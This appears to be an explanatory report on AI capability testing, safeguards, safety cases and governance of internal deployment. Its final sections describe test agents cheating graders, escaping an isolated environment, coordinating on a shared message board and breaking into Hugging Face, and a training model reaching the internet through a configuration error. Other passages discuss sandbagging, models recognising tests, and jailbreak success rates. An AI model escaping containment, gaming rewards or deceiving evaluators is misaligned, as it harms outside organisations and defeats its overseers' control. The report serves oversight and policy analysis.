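A developer that tests an early checkpoint and releases a later one hasn't fully tested the model that people will use. The published results for Mythos Preview, for example, differ a good deal between two checkpoints.

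### One simulated attack, several counts

The table combines AISI's published results for The Last Ones with results that Anterola and colleagues collected. The usual limit per attempt is 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Model | Average steps, of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7 | 0 of 10, with a limit of 10 million tokens |
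| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 11 | 0 of 15, of which 5 had the full budget |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | about 11 | 0 of 10, of which 5 had the full budget |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 22 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (May 2026) | not given | 6 of 10 |
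| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Both counts for Mythos Preview are correct. AISI first tested the model in April, then received a newer checkpoint, which also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues use the newer count of six but list it beside an average of 22 steps, which AISI had published for the older checkpoint. For GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported AISI's original count as two in ten, and AISI gave three in ten in May. AISI didn't explain the change, but a difference of one success in ten attempts is small enough to need no special explanation.

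Even the rise from three to six could easily be luck. If both checkpoints had the same underlying success rate, a difference at least this large would occur about 37 percent of the time. The results on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely, but the results on The Last Ones alone don't show that the newer checkpoint was twice as good.

The computing budget matters at least as much as the number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59 percent when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never succeeds on a small budget may therefore succeed on a larger one. This weakens the result for Opus 4.5, because ten of its fifteen attempts stopped at 10 million tokens.

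A developer that chooses the budget after seeing the results can in effect choose whether its model has crossed the threshold. It could also stop testing after ten failures, or try several sets of tools and report the least successful. Anterola and colleagues therefore want the budget, the tools and the number of attempts fixed in advance.

The right token budget also depends on the purpose of the test. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks so that it can compare old and new ones, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. The limit is sensible for measuring a trend, but a test run under it can't show that a model is safe, because real attackers will spend whatever is worthwhile. AISI put the price of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 for Opus 4.5 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A petty criminal may easily be able to afford next year a budget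 that looks generous this year.

### What ten attempts can show

If a model completes the attack 5 percent of the time, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so most tests of ten attempts would record no success. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success, testers need 59 attempts, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is no larger than 0.05. Those attempts would cost about $5,000 at the price for Opus 4.5.

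At a success rate of 5 percent, a criminal who attacked 59 similar networks would have a 95 percent chance of getting into at least one for the same $5,000, assuming the attempts are independent. That rate is therefore concerning, but a test of only ten attempts will usually produce no successes.

The standard way to express this uncertainty is a confidence interval, the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The exact version that Anterola and colleagues specify, called Clopper–Pearson, gives these ranges at the usual 95 percent level:

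| Completions in ten attempts | Range of underlying success rates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 31% |
| 1 | 0.25 to 45% |
| 2 | 2.5 to 56% |
| 3 | 6.7 to 65% |
| 6 | 26 to 88% |

Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of Opus 4.6 as below 5 percent because it failed all ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to support that figure, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten in about one of every 18 such tests.

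A single success always satisfies the rule that the lower end of the confidence interval must be above zero, because a model with a true success rate of zero could never succeed. For one success in n attempts, the lower end is 1 − 0.975^(1/n), which is about 0.0025 when n is 10 and gets smaller as n grows, but never reaches zero.

Kimi K3 is a real example. Its one completion would trigger the rule, although UK AISI and CAISI found it well behind the leading models. On a separate test of exploiting known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its own choosing in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

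A stricter rule requiring the lower end to exceed 5 percent would take three successes in ten attempts to trigger. A model with an underlying success rate of 20 percent would get that many only about a third of the time, so the rule would usually miss it. It seems better to count one success as enough, since attackers can also succeed by luck.

Testers need to check whether a success was genuine, which a confidence interval can't show. In a harder AISI simulation, Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Testers can only catch this sort of fault by reading the record of what the model did.

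### A trial with people

In the network attack the model works alone, but the lower thresholds for biology concern the help a model gives a person, so a direct test needs people in a laboratory. Researchers can give novices harmless tasks that require some of the same skills as building a weapon. Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 participants. Some participants could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group.

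Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The trial therefore gives no sign that the models helped novices finish, and it is a reason not to assume that a model that answers biology questions well will make someone competent in the lab. But nine completions are too few to rule out a substantial effect. An approximate 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and an improvement of 6 points would nearly double the success rate. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling.

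The result also applies only to models from mid-2025, although the paper appeared in February 2026. It can't show that a later model is safe, and a later model's high score on written questions can't show that the model would have changed the result. The result is also little evidence about thresholds for helping experts. Recruiting, training and supervising people takes months, so developers will usually have replaced the tested models by the time a trial like this is published. Such trials may be most useful for checking whether the quicker tests predict anything about real laboratory work.

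### Tests that stop working

A test is saturated when the best models do so well that its scores no longer distinguish between them. The scores can then show that a model is very capable, but not how far its abilities exceed what the test can measure. Only six tasks in AISI's shorter cyber suite take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate how long a task the models could handle.

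METR has had similar trouble measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR published three incompatible estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider the figures robust. They would not have clearly shown whether the model had crossed a threshold defined in hours of work.

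AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder than The Last Ones. Its machines have automated protection, and it has no planted route to the goal. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that it took five months to build. In AISI's December 2026 results, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt they completed. The median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. A test gives no early warning if one generation of models fails it completely and the next passes it completely. This one also took longer to build than the doubling time AISI estimated in February.

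Another problem is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam's statement that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching or controlling them. This most undermines tests of how a model chooses to behave, because a misaligned model only needs to behave well until the test is over. To distort a test of ability, it would have to fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should minimise the risk of sandbagging when they elicit a model's abilities. One way to try is to train the model further on the task.

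The evidence for deliberate deception of this kind is limited so far. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of any long-term goal. That evidence is reassuring about today's models, but it comes partly from the sort of testing that Selsam expects to stop working. As models get better at recognising tests, failing one becomes less convincing evidence that a model is below a capability threshold, though succeeding is still good evidence that it has the capability.

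### When nobody can rule it out

Because a model's failure on a test proves little, one proposal is to treat a threshold as crossed unless the developer can show that it has not been. Developers did something similar for biology in 2025. OpenAI applied the idea to Critical, its highest cyber threshold, in August 2026, when GPT-6 Astra did well enough in early tests that the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI called this a preliminary assessment, not a classification, and paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

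OpenAI based its assessment on automated tests and expert judgement, and in September it classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. The outside evidence was less clear. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software with no planted flaws. Success on easy challenges rose from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for Astra, but neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. A company that insisted on proof could have used the result in the hardest category to argue that the threshold was still some way off.

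AISI's later results make the precaution look justified. In Zero Energy, the Astra models received only an objective and developed new techniques to reach it, which is close to one of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical. Help Net Security lists important caveats, including that no human or AI responded to the intrusion and that AISI had switched off a major Windows protection. But OpenAI would have had to wait until December for a public test this close to its own wording.

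The main advantage of the rule is that it gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, because they must add safeguards unless they can rule the danger out. If they had to add safeguards only after proving that a model is dangerous, they would benefit from testing it with a small budget and only a few attempts.

The rule will restrict some harmless models, and people who wanted to use them for defence or research will lose time or access. Saturated tests make this worse, because a developer without harder tests can't rule out much. The rule could then apply to nearly every new model, including some far below the threshold, and pressure to relax it would grow.

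The rule also doesn't specify how sure a developer must be. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time, testers would need 299 attempts, which would cost about $50,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in Zero Energy. A frontier developer can afford that, but more attempts can't make up for a simulation that doesn't resemble the real target. The developer also still decides which doubts are serious enough to count, so the rule works best when the developer has written down beforehand what evidence would rule out the danger.

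## Safeguards above a threshold, and the case that they suffice

When a model crosses a threshold for misuse, or its developer can't rule out that it has, people could get at the dangerous ability by using the product or by stealing the weights and running the model themselves. In March 2025, METR reviewed twelve company policies and found measures against theft in all but Naver's and measures against misuse of the product in all but Cohere's.

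### Limiting what users can obtain

A developer usually starts by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can then add classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block the suspicious ones. Account checks let the developer exempt users such as vaccine researchers from the classifiers, which would otherwise flag their legitimate questions, and ban customers it catches misusing the model. Some developers also pay bounties to outsiders who find ways around these measures. Anthropic plans to maintain such a combination for models that could help someone with a basic scientific education make a known chemical or biological weapon.

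Developers combine several safeguards because each fails fairly often. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous request in ten. If they fail independently, only one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same disguise fools all of them, the figure could be as high as one in ten. The developer can't learn which case is closer to the truth by testing each safeguard separately, so it has to attack the whole system at once.

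The best recent comparison of such attacks, by Bengio and colleagues, uses developers' own results for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get around the safeguards about half the time, although the success rate had been falling slightly. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7 percent, and someone who tried 50 times would succeed at least once about 97 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and some requests may never get through. Still, a safeguard that stops 93 percent of attempts does little against a persistent person unless the developer also notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

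These results cover many kinds of attack. Developers have added extra safeguards against the use of their models for biological weapons, so the figures may be too pessimistic for the misuse that worries people most. Bengio and colleagues also describe important gaps in the evidence on how safeguards perform in real use, partly because models and attacks change too fast to study under realistic conditions.

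In July 2026, Anthropic expected its protections against known weapons to remain adequate, but it still would not guarantee this because attackers keep adapting. One of its goals was for its own testers to become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programme combined, which suggests that outsiders may still have been better at finding them.

Most of these measures stop working if a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then run the model without the classifiers or account checks. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others have reversed this with a small amount of further training. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing the dangerous material from the training data looks more durable, especially against complex harms such as weapons development. But the datasets are so large that some dangerous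 material is likely to remain, and the removal can also deprive the model of useful abilities. In late 2025 the best models with published weights were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Safeguards on a closed model may therefore only delay access to its abilities, unless the developers who publish weights find protections that last.

### Protecting the weights

A thief who steals the weights avoids nearly all the cost of making the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND (2024), cites an estimate of $78 million for the computing used to train GPT-4. Running the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND interviewed more than 30 specialists and listed 38 methods that could contribute to a theft, including exploiting outdated software, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It then defined five security levels by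 the kind of attacker each should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor login, regular software updates, limits on access |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
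| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Software that makes copying the weights difficult, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of the weights while the model runs, four independent layers |
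| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage, rules equivalent to those for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

Levels 4 and 5 involve some of the same states, but level 4 covers standard operations, which a state can mount more than 100 times a year, while level 5 covers top-priority ones, which it can mount only a handful of times. Some of the measures at these levels rely on the size of the weights, which can run to terabytes. If hardware lets out only one megabyte a second, a thief needs more than eleven days to copy one terabyte, which gives the security team that long to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

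Anthropic recommends roughly RAND's level 4 for the whole industry once a model can either help with novel chemical or biological weapons or automate AI research. RAND itself doesn't say which level any model needs. The attackers who could best exploit such models include well-funded teams and, for automated research, the strongest states. Level 3 would be too low because it isn't meant to stop intelligence agencies. For models that only help novices make known weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft.

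Level 5 would protect more, but RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Work on it has continued, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites American government standards for classified facilities and for shielding equipment so that it doesn't leak signals.

Anthropic recommends RAND level 4 but doesn't promise to reach it unilaterally. For novel weapons, it plans to extend its existing protections against known weapons. For automated research, it promises ambitious security projects but doesn't name a level they must achieve. OpenAI doesn't name a RAND level in the announcement of its 2025 framework.

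A company has several reasons to avoid the promise. Level 4 requires much larger sacrifices of convenience and productivity than level 3, and may require changes to data centres. A company that meets level 4 may fall behind rivals that don't, which is why Anthropic separates its recommendations for the industry from its own plans. The benefit also depends on other companies' security, since a thief who finds one company too well protected can try another with a similar model. It is also unclear what the promise would require. Some of RAND's experts thought the measures at level 3 would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

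These are reasonable arguments for a common rule, but less convincing reasons for the leading company to wait, because a thief can't get an equally capable model anywhere else.

Anthropic has also left a gap at a lower level. Since May 2025, its security standard for models that help with known weapons has not covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and RAND's level 3 covers them. Anthropic argues that the danger from these models depends on many people using an unguarded one, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works on everything than through theft. It also argues that few employees could steal the weights. But one employee who stole and published the weights would also give many people an unguarded model.

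Even perfect security for the weights would not protect the knowledge of how to train them, and a rival who learned enough of it could train a similar model without stealing the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to this knowledge, which is harder to protect because someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation.

### From lists of controls to safety cases

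Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, specified the protections more capable models would need. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced much of this detail with outcomes the protections had to achieve. By 2026, it no longer listed controls for future capability levels because it had found such lists "overly rigid". It now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about the risk and which attackers the argument should cover.

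Nobody can say years in advance which safeguards will work. A company that commits to a particular classifier may have to keep using it after attackers have learned to defeat it, or after a better method appears. Similarly, Anthropic once specified in its testing rules how much computing power testers should use to elicit a model's capabilities, then dropped the figure because new research could make such details obsolete.

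A safety case puts the argument in a form that others can check. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts. The objective is the claim that the system is safe enough, preferably with a stated limit on risk. The arguments break this claim into smaller ones and give reasons why those would together establish it. Evidence, such as test results, supports the smaller claims. The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds, including who can use the model and which safeguards are running. Readers of a safety case should assume that the system is unsafe unless the case convinces them otherwise.

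To make a safety case, a developer has to show that it followed its safety framework and explain why following the framework makes the model safe. It therefore has to defend its choice of thresholds. It can make a safety case for a training run as well as for a release.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four types of argument and illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond:

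- An inability argument is that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. The robber is an infant.
- A control argument is that it can't do so with the existing restrictions. The robber is in jail.
- A trustworthiness argument is that it could cause a catastrophe but reliably won't. The robber doesn't steal.
- A deference argument is that a credible AI adviser considers the system safe. The head of the security service vouches for the diamond.

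Buhl and colleagues give a similar list that leaves out deference. They expect developers to rely on inability arguments for current systems, then on effective safeguards or the system's own good behaviour as models become more dangerous. Clymer and colleagues think inability arguments can be strong and practical, but only for fairly weak models. For misuse above a threshold, the developer mainly needs a control argument, because it already believes, or can't rule out, that an unrestricted model would be dangerous.

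The move away from lists also has drawbacks. General cybersecurity standards had already moved from fixed levels towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. RAND's researchers thought this reasonable when an organisation mostly risks its own money, but saw a problem when a failure would harm the public, because two organisations can reach very different ideas of what good security requires. Buhl and colleagues concede that outsiders can usually check compliance with a rule more easily than they can judge a long technical argument, parts of which may be secret.

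A developer can use both fixed standards and safety cases. Clymer and colleagues recommend turning safety cases into hard standards where possible and making the reasoning behind each standard explicit. A requirement for multifactor login, for example, doesn't need a new argument each year. It would be sensible to set such basic controls in advance and leave more open-ended questions, such as whether the classifiers are good enough, to a safety case.

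### A small case for biological misuse

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model through a public interface for six months. Its tests show that the model could help a science graduate make a known biological weapon. Following Anthropic's wording for this threshold, the top claim might be that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a biological catastrophe because of the model. A simple case could rest on three sub-claims:

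| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Users can't get sustained dangerous help through the product | Attacks by testers with at least the skill, time and tools of a realistic attacker; bounty results; the share of dangerous requests that the classifiers miss |
| The relevant attackers can't steal the weights | An outside assessment against a RAND level; attempts by hired testers to extract the weights; a record of every copy |
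| If someone does get past the product's safeguards, the developer will stop them before they get enough help to matter | The time the company took to detect and fix earlier failures; drills; proof that monitoring covers every account, including exempted ones |

The case applies only to this release. The developer would need a new case if it published the weights, if it removed a classifier, or if improvements made the model more capable than its testers allowed for. In an example by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in tools and prompts, and has to prepare another case once progress exceeds that.

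The first sub-claim is the most likely to fail. No number of failed attacks can prove it, because a single jailbreak can refute it. Clymer and colleagues point out that the developer must show that its testers are competitive with the people who will attack the model, which is hard because testers won't think of every strategy. A few dozen testers working for some weeks may have to stand in for everyone who uses the model over six months.

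Fast detection, the third sub-claim, offers some protection if the first sub-claim fails. Making a weapon takes a long time, so a jailbreak that works for a weekend is less useful than one that works for months. This is presumably why Anthropic asks for safeguards that are hard to get around "reliably, sustainably", rather than ones that never fail. But the first and third sub-claims may fail together, since a request that looks innocent to a classifier may also look innocent to the people monitoring the account. Fast detection is also of little use if the second sub-claim fails, because the developer can't take back stolen weights.

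If the developer is 95 percent sure of each sub-claim, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 15 percent. The chance of a catastrophe would be lower, because someone would still have to exploit the weakness and carry out the attack. But 15 percent is far above the limit in Buhl and colleagues' example, where the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must stay below one in ten million. A developer would need about 30 million attempts without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a safeguard fails less than once in ten million attempts. The developer would have to base the rest of the case on judgements about how many people would attempt an attack and how far they would get.

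### How strong the case must be

Anthropic's standard for the industry is that a developer should make a "strong argument" that the relevant attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic doesn't define "strong" or "significantly", and it doesn't unconditionally promise to meet the standard at every threshold.

For models at its High and Critical levels, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This wording is no more precise than Anthropic's. Strictly, minimising a risk means making it as small as possible, but "sufficiently" allows the company to stop earlier, and OpenAI doesn't say when in its announcement. It describes the safeguards and the tests of their effectiveness in a Safeguards Report, separate from the report on what the model can do.

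The two standards also differ somewhat, since Anthropic's concerns how good the argument is and whether the model makes catastrophe more likely than before, while OpenAI's concerns how much risk is left after the safeguards. A developer with only a weak argument that little risk remains might still meet OpenAI's standard by luck. Anthropic's wording is better at excluding that case.

Setting a numerical limit wouldn't settle the matter by itself. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during a deployment. For a year-long deployment, this is 10,000 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' example, although both groups have in mind events that could kill thousands of people. Neither group proposes its figure as a standard, but a company could adopt either one and claim to have a strict numerical limit.

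### When the author is also the judge

With standards this loose, much depends on who applies them, and at both companies the people who want to release the model make the final decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a team of the company's safety leaders, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

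Even honest people who set out to show that a system is safe may collect evidence that it is and overlook a way it could fail, and a reviewer who reads only their argument may overlook it too. Clymer and colleagues cite an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. After the inquiry, Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that reviewers would concentrate on possible failures.

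Defenders of safety cases reply that someone other than the author can judge the case. Buhl and colleagues recommend that separate teams inside the company write and review it, and that an independent third party review it too. So far, Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its risk reports only in limited circumstances. An internal review team is easier to arrange, but its members still work for the company that hopes to release the model.

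Another reply comes from experience in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, where a regulator has to approve the safety case before an operator gets a licence. Safety cases spread partly because accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s had undermined confidence in fixed design rules, which gave companies little reason to look for dangers the rules didn't mention. Most practitioners think safety cases work, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge there is little empirical evidence for this.

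The precedent is also weaker for AI than it sounds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that safety cases about whether AI systems are aligned differ significantly from established practice, despite borrowing the name and the basic idea. Safety cases about misuse differ further because they must account for people deliberately looking for ways around a classifier, whereas a pump failure in a power station isn't deliberate. The most useful thing AI companies could copy from the nuclear industry is the regulator's power to refuse approval, which a voluntary safety case doesn't provide.

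The most promising reply is to fund critics to argue the other side. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a risk case against the system, and that judges hear both sides over several rounds of argument. This directly addresses overlooked dangers, because the critics succeed by finding what the developer's safety case missed. It would be especially useful for the first sub-claim in the biological case, where one successful attack is worth more than a long argument. The critics would need to be as capable as the company's own staff and have as much time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators fund them, since a developer that pays its own critics can choose weak ones.

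## Commitments covering training and internal use

A developer has usually been running a model for months by the time it prepares the model for public release. In that time, it has trained the model with tools such as a web browser, tested it with the safeguards off, and let staff use it for real work, including work on the next model. Some models are never released, so a check before release would never cover them.

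Unlike most unfinished products, an AI model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, compares the risk to that of a new aircraft crashing onto bystanders during a test flight. Staff often work with versions that have no guardrails, and a malicious employee, or an intruder with an employee's access, could use one for a cyberattack. A model could also cause harm on its own. Anthropic's models now write most of the company's code, and a misaligned model in that position could hide inconvenient results or steer researchers towards dead ends.

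Anthropic's capability threshold for this danger covers models that staff rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive systems, and that could plausibly commit sabotage with lasting consequences. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could influence both the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models won't commit such sabotage, based on code review, limits on access, monitoring, and tests of whether a model could do it unnoticed. Anthropic also says that if models do much of the research behind a risk assessment, the developer has to consider that the models may have manipulated the evidence.

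OpenAI's written rules covered less of this period. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, a level the company first assigned to GPT-6 Astra. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers publicly released models, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

### Proposals for internal use

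Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposed a broader scheme in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). It mainly feared that a misaligned model working on AI research could shape its successors until the company lost control of them, or that a small group could use powerful models that nobody outside the company knew about to gain power for itself.

Apollo wanted safety frameworks to cover internal use, with tests for scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) and controls in case the tests miss it. Each company would also write down which people and systems may use a model, and for what, and have a dedicated body oversee that use. The company would share selected information with outsiders, including governments, and plan with governments for emergencies.

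Later work suggests that companies have not settled, at least publicly, who is responsible for some basic safety tasks. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, who used safety methods from aviation and nuclear power to study a typical developer that they reconstructed from public documents. They found a named role that could approve temporary use of a model before an audit was complete, but none that could withdraw the approval. Companies may have assigned that job privately. The researchers also couldn't find a named owner for assessing and reporting catastrophic risk from internal use, which California's SB 53 already requires frontier developers to do.

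Anthropic's recommendations go further in restricting who may use a model. Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic wants an internal usage policy that even the chief executive would find hard to bypass.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to build a working attack from a given flaw in a program. OpenAI turned off the safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet.

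Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They could all reach a shared service for installing software, and they used it as a message board.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents reached the internet through a flaw in the shared service, found Hugging Face passwords and keys that people had left exposed online, and ran their own code on its production systems. They also downloaded four private code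 repositories.

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the codes that proved success, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to fool.

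The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach a shared service that was connected to it, so OpenAI was wrong to assume they were contained. OpenAI also expected the agents to work separately, even though they shared the service and a password for it. By pooling what they learned, the agents did things that METR thinks none of them could have done alone.

OpenAI had several chances to discover this earlier:

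| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the shared service | An internal team noticed some forbidden internet access around this time |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Staff investigated and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service, after taking administrator control of it | Took the service offline, made fixes, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
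| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's own research systems | Investigated an alert and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

On 17 July, after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

A test of the finished product would probably have missed the problem. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of task with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Customers have those protections, but OpenAI's own researchers were working without them. Training had also made the behaviour worse. Some agents earned rewards by cheating or by breaking into parts of their environment, and probing the environment in this way became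 more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

AI companies other than OpenAI have had incidents too. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. METR had also documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

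### OpenAI's stage gates

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a policy published in November, covers a model from training onwards. It divides the process into three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The table also draws on *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Stage | Use and access | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
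| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments, with no live internet during frontier training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Practical work by staff, who can give the model access to the wider internet, Slack, code and company systems | The model's alignment, limits built into the surrounding system, and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by customers and the public | Alignment and system limits, with monitoring in most settings |

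OpenAI knows least about a model's behaviour early in training, so it gives the model the least access then. It bans live internet access because it doesn't think alignment research, monitoring or the security of the internet is good enough yet. It also continuously tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of the environment.

The ban still depends on careful engineering. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its isolation, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for 11 days. This time a monitoring model caught the problem, according to the company's account in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

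OpenAI is vague about who decides whether a model passes a gate. It says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A firm commitment would specify which decisions they must review and who can refuse to let a model pass.

The gates also wouldn't have stopped the July attack, which happened entirely during the research stage. To prevent another one, OpenAI has to decide when it is safe to train and test a model.

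### The case for continuing a training run

OpenAI had proposed a way to decide this in September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this part of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, which is how OpenAI's agents learned that cheating could earn rewards. The paper's guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

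The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main technical requirements, which amount to three claims that a developer has to support:

- Training isn't teaching the model to misbehave. The developer checks the tasks and graders for ways to cheat, penalises models that exploit them, and tracks whether models recognise tests, with limits that block the run. The graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning, because a model could learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of it.
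- A model that misbehaves can't get out. The developer uses versions of the model from the run to attack its own isolation, including every service the model could touch.
- If a model does get out, someone will notice and stop it in time. This requires live monitoring and records that nobody can alter afterwards. A run also pauses automatically if an urgent alert goes unanswered.

The first two claims would have forced OpenAI to examine the impossible tasks and the shared service. The automatic pause would have helped less, because staff answered the alert on 27 June and let the test continue. A rule OpenAI introduced in August addresses that mistake better. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff should pause the work after a likely breach of a critical security boundary unless they can establish within 30 minutes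 that the alert is false. A real breach is therefore enough reason to stop, even if it seems minor.

The guidelines are also clearer about who decides. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should have a veto. They would include a research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The veto would give the head of safety more power than the Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. In their performance reviews, the managers in charge of a run would also be held accountable for its safety case and any incidents.

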